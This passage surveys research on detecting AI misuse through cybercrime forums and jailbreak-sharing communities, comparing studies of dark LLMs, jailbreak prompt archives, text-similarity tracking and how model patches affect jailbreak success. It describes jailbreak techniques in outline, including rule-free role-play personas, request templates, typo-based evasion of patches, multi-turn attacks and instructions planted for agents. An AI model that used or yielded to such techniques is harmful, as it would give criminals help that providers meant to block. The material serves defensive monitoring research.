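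The lead has disappeared over time. For names that first appeared on forums in the years up to 2012, the median lead was four to nine years. It then fell steadily and turned negative in 2016. Paladini and colleagues suggest that security companies now watch more closely and that forum users have moved to private channels such as Telegram.

Part of the fall is probably an artefact of the period the records cover. Because they start in 2002, a name that first appeared on a forum in 2003 could be up to 20 years ahead of the reports but barely a year behind them. For a name from 2021, the reverse is true. This would pull the median down even if the forums had not changed. By a rough calculation, this effect alone would bring the median to zero in about 2012, the midpoint of the records. The observed median was still positive several years later, so the forums probably had a real lead in the early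 years. It is harder to say how much of that lead they have since lost.

The study reports error rates only for extracting names from text. In forum posts, 82% of the names the software extracted were correct, and it found 85% of the names present. For security reports, the figures were 86% and 88%. The team then matched names by exact spelling, which can link a forum post to a report about something else. No complete list of real threats exists, so the team could not count these false matches.

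Lead times have the same selection problem. Calculating one requires two dates, so a name that forum users discussed but no security company ever reported is left out. Sapienza and colleagues came closer to a live test. Their software, as described by Paladini and colleagues, monitors Twitter and hacker forums and raises an alert when an unfamiliar term appears. But the work covered only about four months of data, and Paladini and colleagues criticise it for not checking the alerts against the historical record.

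### What a dated test for AI misuse would need

The malware method should transfer well to dark LLMs with brand names. A researcher could measure the time between the first forum post and the first security report for each name. The method would miss unnamed jailbreaks, much as a search of Drugs-Forum by name missed the synthetic cannabinoids.

Forum mentions of a jailbreak are unlikely to precede official detection by 20 months, because a jailbreak can go from discovery to use in minutes. A drug has to reach users, harm somebody and pass through a laboratory before it enters the toxicology record, and each step allows more time for forum mentions to appear first.

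The independent date is also harder to define. Someone who finds a jailbreak for a commercial chatbot normally tries it before telling others that it works. The company's logs would therefore contain the first use before any forum had the first post, and the lead time would almost always be negative. The forum could still be useful, because the company may not have noticed that first use. The more informative dates come later, when the company recognises the technique and when people other than its inventor begin to use it. Once a company has the text of a jailbreak, it can search its old logs to find when other people began using it, much as the toxicologists went back through their old data.

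The first of these dates is independent only if the company did not learn of the jailbreak from the forum. If its staff read the same posts as the monitor, they would appear to confirm its alerts without having any separate evidence.

A good dataset would start with every jailbreak and tool that a monitor flagged over a fixed period, including those that did not work. The monitor would save each post as it appeared and record the model and version it concerned. The researchers would need to decide in advance when two similar texts count as one jailbreak. Company staff who had not seen the alerts would list the techniques they had found independently and the date they found each one. Comparing the two lists would give precision and recall as well as lead time. Each item would need the same follow-up period, perhaps six months, to avoid the distortion in the malware study.

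Only the AI companies could supply the second list. They now publish mainly the misuse cases they choose to describe, so relying on those would bring back the selection problem. For open-weight models run on private computers, researchers would need another independent record, such as evidence from a police investigation. That evidence may appear months after the event, so a forum could seem to have a long lead only because the official record was slow.

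## What text analysis of cybercrime forums shows about AI misuse

Researchers who study AI discussions on cybercrime forums mostly want to know how common they are and what criminals say in them. Unlike the drug researchers, they seldom date first mentions. But they use much the same tools as CASSANDRA, and one team measured how often those tools failed. The results help to show whether text analysis could detect a new jailbreak or misuse tool.

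### From 808,526 threads to 3,203

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt", "model" and "AI". If a term appeared in one post, they kept the whole thread, since a reply often makes no sense without the question above it. Of the 808,526 threads this produced, they dropped all that began before November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 up to 10 December 2025. This removed about seven in eight of the matching threads. Some of those dealt with earlier kinds of AI, but many must have matched only because "model" and "prompt" are ordinary words.

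The team next ran a topic model, software that sorts texts into groups by subject without being given the subjects in advance. It produced 122 topics, of which the researchers judged 11 to be about AI. Most of those were about spam, search rankings, image generation, coding help or jobs. One covered jailbreaks and WormGPT, the best-known dark LLM. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month.

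Two researchers read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 from across the topics, and a language model selected the other 2,603. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

### Dark LLMs lost their audience

Until late 2024, developers advertised new dark LLMs on most major forums. Other users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the tools could not write working code without an expert's help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used a dark LLM to learn or build anything. In 2024, the apparent developers of one widely reported product, by then off the market, wrote that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

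Talk of dark LLMs has declined since early 2024, and forum users have largely turned to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most. Some moved to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but these were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards make misuse harder. Forum text is well suited to tracking such shifts, because three years of complaints can show users moving from one product to another even if no single post is reliable.

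Discussion of using AI to mass-produce web articles also peaked early and then fell. The researchers suspect this decline reflected success, because people stopped asking how to do it once they knew. They interpreted the other decline as failure. They based this distinction on reading the posts, since a chart of mentions alone could not have shown it.

They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The last seven months added about 11,000 threads a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Greater interest in AI probably explains some of this increase, but wider collection or many chatbot-written posts could also have contributed, and the paper does not separate these causes. From January, many forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude for ordinary programming. Jailbreaks became more elaborate. People sought and sold services for removing the watermarks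 that AI companies put on images, and scammers sold access to Claude that they did not have.

The 2026 findings come from a narrower sample: the team read 575 threads, 548 of which a language model had picked using labels about AI-assisted coding. In the earlier round, the researchers found that threads chosen this way gave a misleading picture of the forums when taken alone. The shift to Claude is probably real, since a separate keyword count also shows that threads naming it increased rapidly in early 2026. But the team could easily have missed a new kind of jailbreak that year.

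### Why a new technique ends up among the outliers

For early warning, the most useful part of the paper is the team's test of its topic model on threads known to be about AI. The threads came from the six AI boards on one forum, and the model left 43.7% of them unclassified.

The software first turns each thread into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then treats each dense cluster of threads as a topic. Hughes and colleagues set the minimum topic size at ten threads. The software labels threads without enough close neighbours as outliers.

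A new technique starts with one thread, which is too few to form a topic, however important the technique is. If the wording is unusual, the software treats the thread as an outlier. If the thread describes a jailbreak and mentions ChatGPT and refusals, as most jailbreak threads do, the software may add it to the existing jailbreak topic. In either case, an analyst looking at a chart of topics would see nothing new. By the time ten similar threads exist, the technique has spread, and the jailbreak may have stopped working. Lowering the minimum number of threads per topic would help, but it would also create many tiny topics, most of them probably of no interest.

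New drug names are easier to find. DAGON, the CASSANDRA team's classifier, needed about ten short passages to classify an unfamiliar word, while a topic model set up like this one needs ten whole threads.

The language model was better at finding threads than at sorting them. The team ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on its own machines to keep control of the data. In four days the model went through all 97,895 threads and picked out the 2,603. The researchers roughly estimated that 80% of those were relevant, which is somewhat above the 67% precision that Fisher and colleagues measured on tweets about drug harms. The Cambridge team did not measure recall.

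The model also had to label whether each thread's writer used AI for coding, discussed it in general, described a change of practice or reported overcoming a barrier. It got almost every label wrong. The team had tried the instructions on 100 threads beforehand and found the results acceptable. However, the two rarest labels went to only one thread in 280 across the full sample, so the 100 test threads contained hardly any examples of them. Anyone testing a detector for new jailbreaks will face the same problem, because new jailbreaks are rarer still.

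Much stronger models are now available and would probably label more accurately, but they would still depend on someone's description of what to look for. Hughes and colleagues conclude that such tools "can largely only give you what you already know to ask for". Their random and topic samples included uses of AI that were entirely missing from the language model's selection, and those uses were far more common.

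### A fixed word list on Dread

Dread is a large English-language forum on the anonymity network Tor, organised into communities like Reddit's. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread and searched them for 32 AI-related terms. Of the 373,024 posts and comments, 1,102 (0.3%) matched.

| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
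|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Fraud methods and refunds | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen cards and skimmers | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fake identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Bank fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community wrote 18% of the text and made 62% of the AI mentions. Sundriyal and colleagues group the first three rows as "upstream", where criminals exchange knowledge before a fraud takes place, and write that 86% of AI content is there, though their own counts give 97%. The upstream communities write 91% of everything in the collection, so they would have most of the AI content even if it were spread evenly, but it is concentrated in the hacking community.

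Either the dates or the monthly rate is also wrong. The paper reports 1,019 mentions in the 35 months after ChatGPT's release, or 29.1 a month, which is 20 times the earlier rate. But it gives January 2026 as the end of the data, which is 38 months after the release. That would make the rate 26.8 mentions a month, about 19 times the earlier rate. The published rate would be right if collection had stopped in October 2025.

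Unlike CASSANDRA's figures, these are not adjusted for the volume of discussion, which matters more than the correction. Total activity in the nine communities ranged from about 250 to 7,500 posts and comments a month. Discussion of AI must have risen, since people could not discuss ChatGPT before it existed, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that monitoring the upstream communities could provide early warning. AI terms first appeared in the bank-fraud community 18 months after ChatGPT's release and in the money-laundering community after 27 months. These gaps are weak evidence of lead time because they are based on the earliest of only three and five posts, respectively, and one overlooked post could shorten either gap by months. The date when someone on a laundering board first used a listed AI term may also have little to do with when launderers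 began using AI.

A more serious gap is that the list omits DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models that forum users regard as easy to jailbreak. Somebody who wrote only that DeepSeek refuses less than its rivals would not have been counted as discussing AI. As with CASSANDRA's keywords, a search will miss a new product until somebody adds its name. The list does include "KYC verification", the identity check banks carry out on customers, which fraudsters can discuss without mentioning AI.

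English search terms also miss much of what people write in other languages. In *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, Mischinger, Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) describe language barriers as a significant challenge and work out the meaning of criminal jargon from its context, much as DAGON did with drug names.

### Fewer conversations, more selective forums

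Cybercrime forums contain so much text that every team has to discard most of it unread. *Using a Stack to Find an AI Needle* (Schröer, Seideman and colleagues, 2025) uses topic modelling to narrow the search. If 0.3% of posts mentioned AI, as on Dread, a team with a million posts would still have 3,000 to read.

In a smaller study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) searched the archive of Flare, a threat-intelligence company. The archive includes XSS, Exploit and RAMP, which are harder to enter because they admit members only by invitation or after vetting. A plain-language search for discussion of AI and its malicious uses returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers reviewed a summary of each thread and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

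They therefore read 78 summaries for every conversation they kept. This ratio overstates the number of false alarms, because the team excluded some AI subjects, including sexual images and long lists of free tools. But it indicates how much reading a broad search requires, even after software has translated and summarised the threads.

Dupont and colleagues rated 32% of the conversations as technically advanced and 40% as basic. Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the themes they coded, and doubts about the value of AI made up 8.8%. Experienced users dismissed many of the criminal tools as jailbroken versions of ordinary models. The team concluded that criminal use of AI was still experimental and driven by curiosity in the first half of 2025, though some people were adapting it for scams, such as automated calls to victims. Hughes and colleagues had found similar patterns on forums that anyone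 can join.

DeepSeek was the second most discussed legal tool, after ChatGPT. It appeared in 17 of the 61 relevant conversations, so its absence from the Dread word list probably had a noticeable effect.

The conversations also mentioned 27 AI products with criminal uses. WormGPT came up in 13 of the 50 threads on such products and FraudGPT in nine, but 21 appeared only once or twice. A monitor looking for new tools would be most interested in those 21, but a ranking by number of mentions would put them at the bottom. It would also be hard to tell which of them exist. One XSS user was looking for "DarkGPT", supposedly available only on the dark web, and another replied that it sounded like marketing for beginners.

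Analysts may not know what a product is even when its name is well known. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), WormGPT's promoters said it ran on GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model. A forum user in the Dupont study wrote that WormGPT just passed requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached. Text analysis can find such conflicting claims but cannot determine which is true.

### Why security companies report a surge

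Security companies often report much steeper increases. KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025) gives a 52% rise in jailbreak discussions on cybercrime forums in 2024 and a 200% rise in mentions of malicious AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* gives the second figure as 200% in the headline and 219% in the text.

KELA and the Cambridge team of Hughes and colleagues both saw interest shift towards jailbreaks, but their findings on dark LLMs conflict. KELA's count of dark LLM mentions tripled in a year when the Cambridge team saw discussion fall.

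The choice of period could account for part of this, since KELA compared one year with the next, while Hughes and colleagues followed the trend month by month. Suppose forum users start mentioning certain tools in October 2023, 100 times a month, for a total of 300 that year. In 2024 they keep up that rate through June and then drop to 50 mentions a month, for a total of 900. The annual total rises by 200%, even though monthly mentions have halved by December 2024.

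KELA also counted mentions, while the Cambridge researchers counted threads. Their sources differed too, since KELA's platform covers Telegram channels as well as forums, according to SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025). If 20 channels repost one news story about WormGPT, that adds 20 mentions even though no new tool has appeared. Companies like KELA also keep adding sources, which raises the count unless they adjust for it. KELA's headline findings give percentages without the number of posts, so an outsider cannot tell whether mentions rose from 100 to 300 or from 100,000 to 300,000.

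*Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched three forums for the names of uncensored language models, meaning open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and collected 16,106 listings. Only 32 remained after filtering for terms related to language models and checking the text and images by hand, so publishing the first count would have overstated the number of relevant listings by a factor of about 500. Twenty of the 32 promoted an application, and the rest mostly shared instructions for building one.

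Security companies also disagree. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) reports that AI-powered attacks came up only sporadically on underground forums before 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the surge KELA reported in 2024. BI.ZONE examined more than 7,400 AI-related posts and found that over 77% concerned ways to get around the restrictions on public models, about six times the share of jailbreaking among the themes in the Dupont study. The two shares have different denominators, and each depends heavily on which posts the researchers included. Group-IB, another security company, found almost as many jailbreak posts in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2024. The average monthly number therefore rose by at most a third, which is more consistent with the academic work.

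Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat, which is a good reason to ask for the underlying counts. But some companies publish findings that do little to help sales. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* predicts that criminal AI "won't explode in 2026" and finds that the market has settled on jailbreak services for commercial models rather than independent criminal models. The Cambridge team saw the same change in the forum threads it studied.

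### Posts that chatbots wrote

AI, the technology the researchers are trying to track, now generates some of the text on these forums. Hughes and colleagues found members using chatbots to write long, bullet-pointed explanations of basic security concepts, apparently to build a reputation. Several forums also had official chatbots, some of which expanded news bulletins into posts. In 2026 so many people were using AI to polish their writing that posts began to sound alike. Complaints about declining quality made up 4.8% of the themes in the Dupont study.

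An AI-written explainer about jailbreaking will contain most of the words on any keyword list, so a search will return it. A topic model is also likely to group fluent posts on a common theme, while someone who has found something new may write two clumsy lines that end up among the outliers. If a forum bot summarises the news, every AI story in the press can also produce a "forum mention" shortly afterwards.

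None of these studies estimated what share of the posts were AI-written. The CASSANDRA team did not have this problem with its drug posts because its archive ended in early 2016, but a team repeating that work today would have to consider it.

Dupont and colleagues note that security analysts also join these forums under false identities and have to contribute regularly to keep their access. An unknown number of the messages in the study may be theirs.

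### Silent experts and closed channels

The main objection to all these studies is that the people worth watching may not post where researchers can see them. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anybody can join and acknowledge that they cannot see into invitation-only groups. Communities may also have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. Sophos' *AI in the underground* suggests that some criminals are testing AI without discussing it on forums.

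Hughes and colleagues reply that criminals who found a profitable use for AI would probably sell tools, guides or support, as they do with other services, and that some of that trade should reach the open forums. The Dupont study partly supports this, because members of vetted forums voiced many of the same doubts.

The argument is stronger for tools, which need customers, than for jailbreaks. Someone with a working jailbreak for a commercial chatbot has a reason to keep it secret, because the AI company can block the technique if it finds out. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that even members of vetted forums may share common knowledge and keep the valuable part to themselves. They also mention that state-sponsored attackers used AI to run much of a cyber-espionage campaign. That information came from Anthropic, whose model the attackers had used.

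Telegram is probably the largest gap in this evidence. In November 2025, Flare collected about 4.5 million posts from forums and marketplaces and more than 240 million messages from Telegram channels, but none of the 163 conversations came from Telegram. In June 2026, a user of Exploit told other members that sellers were offering cheap jailbreaks through Telegram channels and bots. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) confirms that such offers existed for several Claude models, though ZeroFox found none for the two newest.

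Companies can collect data from many of these channels, though private chats are harder to reach. "Closed" can therefore just mean that academics have not gathered the data.

### What a forum monitor could catch

Counting names works for branded dark LLMs; Hughes and colleagues could follow WormGPT from month to month. For unnamed jailbreaks, it would be better to have someone read the outliers every day. If 43.7% of the whole Cambridge sample were outliers, there would have been about 38 new outlier threads a day up to December 2025, which one analyst could read. At the 2026 rate there would be closer to 160 a day, so a language model would have to make a first selection, and it might discard threads its instructions did not anticipate.

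On 10 June 2026, a day after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, a user of the forum ReHub claimed to have got round its restrictions and posted the material. ZeroFox reported the claim without saying whether it was true. An analyst reading new threads would have seen it that day, whereas a topic model would have needed nine more like it to detect it.

Ideas discussed on cybercrime forums often begin elsewhere. In January 2025, an XSS user who had seen news reports about GhostGPT asked whether it existed. In July, another XSS user posted a link to an academic paper from the previous month on a new jailbreaking method. In April 2026, Sophos found a forum administrator announcing a malware-hiding tool in almost the same words that someone had used on X a day earlier. Hughes and colleagues argue that new techniques rarely originate in the cybercrime underground, which lacks the money and skills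 for research and mostly adapts what academics, companies and governments produce.

The first person to describe a substance on a drug forum may be one of the first to have taken it, but the first post about a jailbreak on a crime forum may only show that criminals have noticed something already public. An AI company could still use that information to decide which of many published techniques to block first.

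## Jailbreak prompts collected from open communities, and how long they keep working

If crime forums mostly pass on jailbreaks already published elsewhere, a monitor should be able to find them earlier at the source. Several teams have collected jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They had to work out how to track texts that often have no name, and some measured how long those texts stayed in circulation. Much of the evidence dates from 2023, when jailbreaks seem to have lasted longer than they do now.

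### 1,405 jailbreaks from 14 sources

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 15,140 prompts collected between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. It counts 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them in a place meant for jailbreaks. Three people independently checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost every time.

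Jailbreaks were much easier to find in some communities than in others. The general ChatGPT community on Reddit had 163,549 posts and yielded 176 jailbreaks, or one in about 930 posts. A smaller community devoted to jailbreaking had 1,602 posts and yielded 225, or about one in seven. The team relied on tags and standard prompt layouts to find jailbreaks, so it would have missed any described in passing under an unrelated heading.

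Discord was harder to search because people can join its servers only through invitation links. The team searched a public directory of servers for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 largest and found six with channels for collecting prompts. This method would have missed small servers whose members did not want visitors.

Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once, so a monitor that followed known authors would miss most newcomers. But 28 accounts kept producing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared nine each on average, which together could make up nearly a fifth of the collection. The busiest account shared 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days and quickly adapted its jailbreaks to newer models.

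### Following a text instead of a name

A chemist can see that two drugs are related by comparing their molecules, and Shen and colleagues compared the text of jailbreaks in a similar way. For every pair, they calculated the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. This distance converts into a similarity score, usually from 0 to 1. For example, "open the door" and "open a door" are three edits apart and score 0.77. "Let me in" means much the same as "open the door", but the two score no more than about 0.3.

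The team linked any two jailbreaks that scored above 0.5. It then ran the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose members have more links with each other than with outsiders, and found 131 groups. Each group is roughly an early version and the variations that other people wrote. This method doesn't need keywords, and relying on them was the main weakness of the CASSANDRA crawl. A text unlike anything in the collection also stands out as soon as somebody posts it, whereas the Cambridge topic model needed ten similar threads. However, the score shows only that a text is unusual. The team knew that the texts were jailbreaks because the people who posted them had said so.

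Text similarity can still match a jailbreak prompt after small edits. If somebody changes one word in 20 to get past a filter, the new version scores about 0.95 against the old one and joins the same group. Drug monitors have more trouble with small changes, because a slightly altered molecule gets a new name that a search for the old one will miss.

The method fails when a prompt is thoroughly reworded, and a chatbot can reword a long prompt in seconds. Translations into another language also score close to zero. Searching with embeddings, which the Cambridge team used to place texts with similar meanings close together, should find more of these rewritten versions, but it also brings in harmless material. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for the model to play a character in a game or story.

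*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) counted two prompts as duplicates if their embedding similarity was at least 0.85, which reduced a newer collection from 312 prompts to 198. The number of "new" jailbreaks depends on this threshold, so anyone who reports a rise should publish the threshold and keep it fixed.

The harmful request inside a jailbreak can also distort the comparison. Many jailbreaks are templates with a gap for the request. If two people fill the same short template with different long requests, the two texts will look unrelated. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, had a language model separate the template from the request, which it did correctly 95% of the time.

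Piet and colleagues also applied a stricter standard for inclusion. From 2,674 supposed jailbreaks in the archive that Shen's team had built, they kept only the 900 or so that would work with any harmful request. They discarded more than 1,000 long role-play scenarios from the website FlowGPT that people had written to get sexual or otherwise explicit stories. An AI company may want to stop those too, but a monitor concerned with crime would have found about two-thirds of the archive irrelevant.

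### Jailbreaks with no text to match

Multi-turn jailbreaks leave no single text to compare, because the user works towards a harmful request over several messages, each of which may look innocent. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who study red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The interviewees emphasised that tests should include such conversations as well as single prompts. One had found that attackers can spread an attack over several turns and conceal what they want.

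Somebody who shares a multi-turn technique on a forum may describe it in a sentence without pasting the conversation, and two people can describe the same technique in different words. The monitor then has to compare ideas, so a human reader or a language model must summarise each post. Existing collections are little help in developing this kind of comparison because they favour techniques that fit into a single prompt. Piet and colleagues removed multi-turn jailbreaks from their data, partly because single prompts are simpler to study and more common in existing datasets.

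Another difficulty is that text searches miss what is inside images. If a user hides a request in a picture, a search will find at most the caption, and it will miss even an ordinary prompt posted as a screenshot. One of the two datasets that Shen and colleagues reused consisted of 50 prompts that other researchers had extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit. None was a jailbreak, but the sample is too small to show how often people share jailbreaks this way.

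The attack text may not be on a forum at all when the target is an agent, a model that can read files, browse the web and take actions. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or document and wait for the agent to read them. Gasmi and colleagues explain that this works because a model receives its legitimate instructions and outside content in the same stream of text. Whether the attack succeeds also depends on what the agent has permission to do, so text that is harmless in one product may be dangerous in another.

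Piet and colleagues detect jailbreaks by testing what a prompt does instead of relying on its wording, a method they call active monitoring. Their software takes exchanges in which the model gave a harmful answer, separates the template from the request, and inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each about a different kind of harm. It reports a jailbreak if the answers fall into at least five categories of harm. It requires several categories because a long violent story may produce a violent answer whatever request it contains, but that would count as only one category.

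Active monitoring missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, while the team's best trained detector missed 0.2% at the same rate. But active monitoring caught some machine-generated jailbreaks that the trained detector missed because they looked nothing like its training examples. Active monitoring would therefore be more useful for alerting analysts to new techniques than for blocking users automatically.

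A forum monitor could run the same test on every template it collects, without access to a company's logs. It would have to choose the target model carefully, because a template that works on a small open-weight model, like the one Piet and colleagues used, may fail on a commercial chatbot. Gasmi and colleagues tried 71 ways of rewriting prompts on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, and only 12 succeeded more than 2% of the time on both companies' models. The test also handles one prompt at a time, so it does not solve the multi-turn problem, and it does not show whether an answer would be useful to a criminal.

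### Where new techniques first appear

In 2023, jailbreaks usually spread from Reddit and Discord to elsewhere. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks reached prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later on average. The researchers first saw the oldest major family, in which the model plays a character with no rules, on a Reddit community on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other Reddit communities and Discord about a month later.

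Another family of prompts took much longer to spread beyond Discord. It appeared on the websites after 109 days and on Reddit after 142. Members had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. Someone monitoring only Reddit would have seen it 142 days later than someone inside the Discord server.

Users then moved to websites, which supplied more than three-quarters of the new jailbreaks in the collection from September 2023 onward. Two of the latest major families appeared only on FlowGPT. Anyone monitoring a fixed list of Reddit communities would have seen an apparent decline in jailbreaking that autumn because much of it had moved elsewhere.

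These results show which of the 14 sources came first but cannot show where a technique originated, because the team did not search research papers or crime forums and had almost nothing from Twitter. The later study by Gasmi and colleagues covered more kinds of source. Their software checked Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site where programmers share code), X and security forums every hour from January to May 2025. Of the 198 distinct jailbreaks it found, 85 came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from the forums.

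None of the 198 prompts came from X. The software followed security researchers there, who may be more likely to announce a discovery or link to it than to post the full text. Their posts could still give an early hint that a technique exists, but a collection limited to complete prompts would not include them.

Gasmi and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that users conceive and refine jailbreaks on Discord before these spread to other platforms. They took a snapshot, so they know where the software collected each prompt but not how it got there, and their diagram of a jailbreak moving between platforms is a hypothetical example. Discord's share of the collection also depends on how many servers they joined. Their account of the filtering is hard to follow because they report that 2.1 million posts a day yielded 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, yet the whole five-month collection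 contains 198.

Hobbyists work fastest when a new model comes out. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoke models into producing harmful or unwanted output, many of whom don't do it as a job. It also notes that people publicly exposed weaknesses within hours of each major release by a large technology company. The crime-forum user who claimed to have got round Fable 5's restrictions posted a day after its release, so others may have been first. A monitor with limited staff would do well to schedule them around launches.

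Records of real conversations could show how inventive ordinary users are, including those who never post their prompts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections containing 2.2 million conversations. Some came from websites offering free access to chatbots, others from hacking events where people tried to break the chatbots. The team analysed about 104,000 of the conversations using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far software could compress the text. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and in the one collection with a long enough record they did not become more complex over time.

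Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and they worry that researchers could publish more sophisticated methods that ordinary people then copy. If they are right, anyone monitoring forums should also read new research papers, because a paper could introduce a kind of jailbreak that hobbyists would not have invented.

However, the evidence for this limit is weak because the team identified jailbreaks using software that scores offensive language. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model used such language, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user did. A polite request disguised as a programming problem would count as an ordinary conversation even if the model supplied something dangerous in inoffensive language. The definition therefore tends to exclude the more sophisticated techniques that the team wanted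 to measure.

Creo and colleagues classified about 5% of conversations as jailbreak attempts, but their measure probably also counts many people who were only being rude. Piet and colleagues took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, one of the same collections, read the 1,200 that had produced a toxic answer, and found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.3% of the full sample. The samples differ, and Piet's team would have missed jailbreaks that failed, but a gap that large still suggests that offensive language is a poor guide to jailbreaking.

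Hughes and colleagues doubt that laboratory methods spread as easily as Creo and colleagues fear, and they consider laboratory jailbreaks a poor guide to what criminals will use. They argue that a technique a well-funded team can demonstrate may cost more than it earns or work less well than an old script. Piet and colleagues likewise left machine-generated jailbreaks out of their main dataset because they are expensive to produce, require expertise and are less common in practice.

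The timing of jailbreak activity after ChatGPT's release fits the view that crime forums adapt what others have invented. Shen and colleagues found a few jailbreaks in hobbyist communities in December 2022, within weeks of the release. On the crime forums that the Cambridge team studied, threads about jailbreaks and WormGPT increased only some months later. The comparison is rough because one team counted prompts and the other counted threads, but it suggests that analysts could look for new techniques in hobbyist communities and use crime forums to learn which ones criminals have adopted.

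### What ends a signal: bans and patches

Discussion of a drug usually falls after a ban. Ledberg (2015) followed eight new substances on Flashback, a large Swedish forum, and found that discussion of seven fell dramatically. *Fentanyl analogs on the Swedish webforum flashback* (Moeller, Svensson and Munksgaard, 2021) reports that the substances averaged between 2.8 and 20.8 posts a day over about six months before the ban, and between 0.3 and 3.9 over about six months afterwards.

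Moeller and colleagues repeated the exercise with 24 opioids, nearly all of them variants of fentanyl, which Sweden bans individually. They collected 8,761 posts from 2012 to 2019 and had enough data to compare posting before and after a legal change in 13 cases. Posting fell significantly in nine of them. Posts about acryl fentanyl, the most discussed opioid, fell from 8.4 a day to 0.7. Meanwhile, discussion shifted to variants that were still legal.

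Some of these falls might have happened without a ban, since interest in a drug can fade by itself. Posts about butyr fentanyl had already fallen to about one every three days before Sweden banned it. The team did not run the same comparison on drugs that stayed legal.

For the fentanyl variants that Sweden eventually classified as narcotics, classification came an average of 469 days after introduction, and the shortest gap was 182 days. The Swedish authorities post online which substances they are reviewing, and forum users discussed the dates. A monitor can therefore record when the law changed and compare posts from before and after.

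A jailbreak stops working once the AI company blocks it with a patch, whereas a banned drug has the same effects as before. The company may not announce the patch, so outsiders have to discover it by testing.

Shen and colleagues put 390 forbidden questions to three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked the questions with and without jailbreaks from the 11 largest families, and counted how often each version answered.

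| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak (average) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% |

The jailbreaks worked about equally well in March and June. By November, adding a jailbreak to a question made the model much less likely to answer. It refused to add one and one when the question came with a known jailbreak. This suggests OpenAI had trained the model to recognise the jailbreaks themselves, without making it stricter about the questions.

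Such a defence is vulnerable to rewording. The best jailbreak succeeded 48% of the time on the November version, and 78% after the team added typos to 5% of the words. Three jailbreaks from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes. A patch can therefore block one version of a jailbreak while the technique still works, much as a ban on one fentanyl variant shifts the market to the next. A monitor could at least connect the modified jailbreak with the original easily, because most of the text is the same.

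Creo and colleagues date the improvement differently. In conversation logs, they found that offensive replies fell in June 2023, after an update, and stayed lower. Shen and colleagues saw almost no change in jailbreak success that month. The two teams probably measured different things, since a model can become more polite in everyday conversation without becoming harder to jailbreak.

The collection also shows how long users kept sharing jailbreaks. About nine in ten of the 131 families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted an average of 42 days from first post to last, compared with 208 days for the larger families. Part of this difference is expected, because a family with more posts is likely to have a longer gap between its first and last. These figures don't measure how long the jailbreaks worked, since people may keep copying one that has stopped working, and a working one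 may disappear because nobody noticed it.

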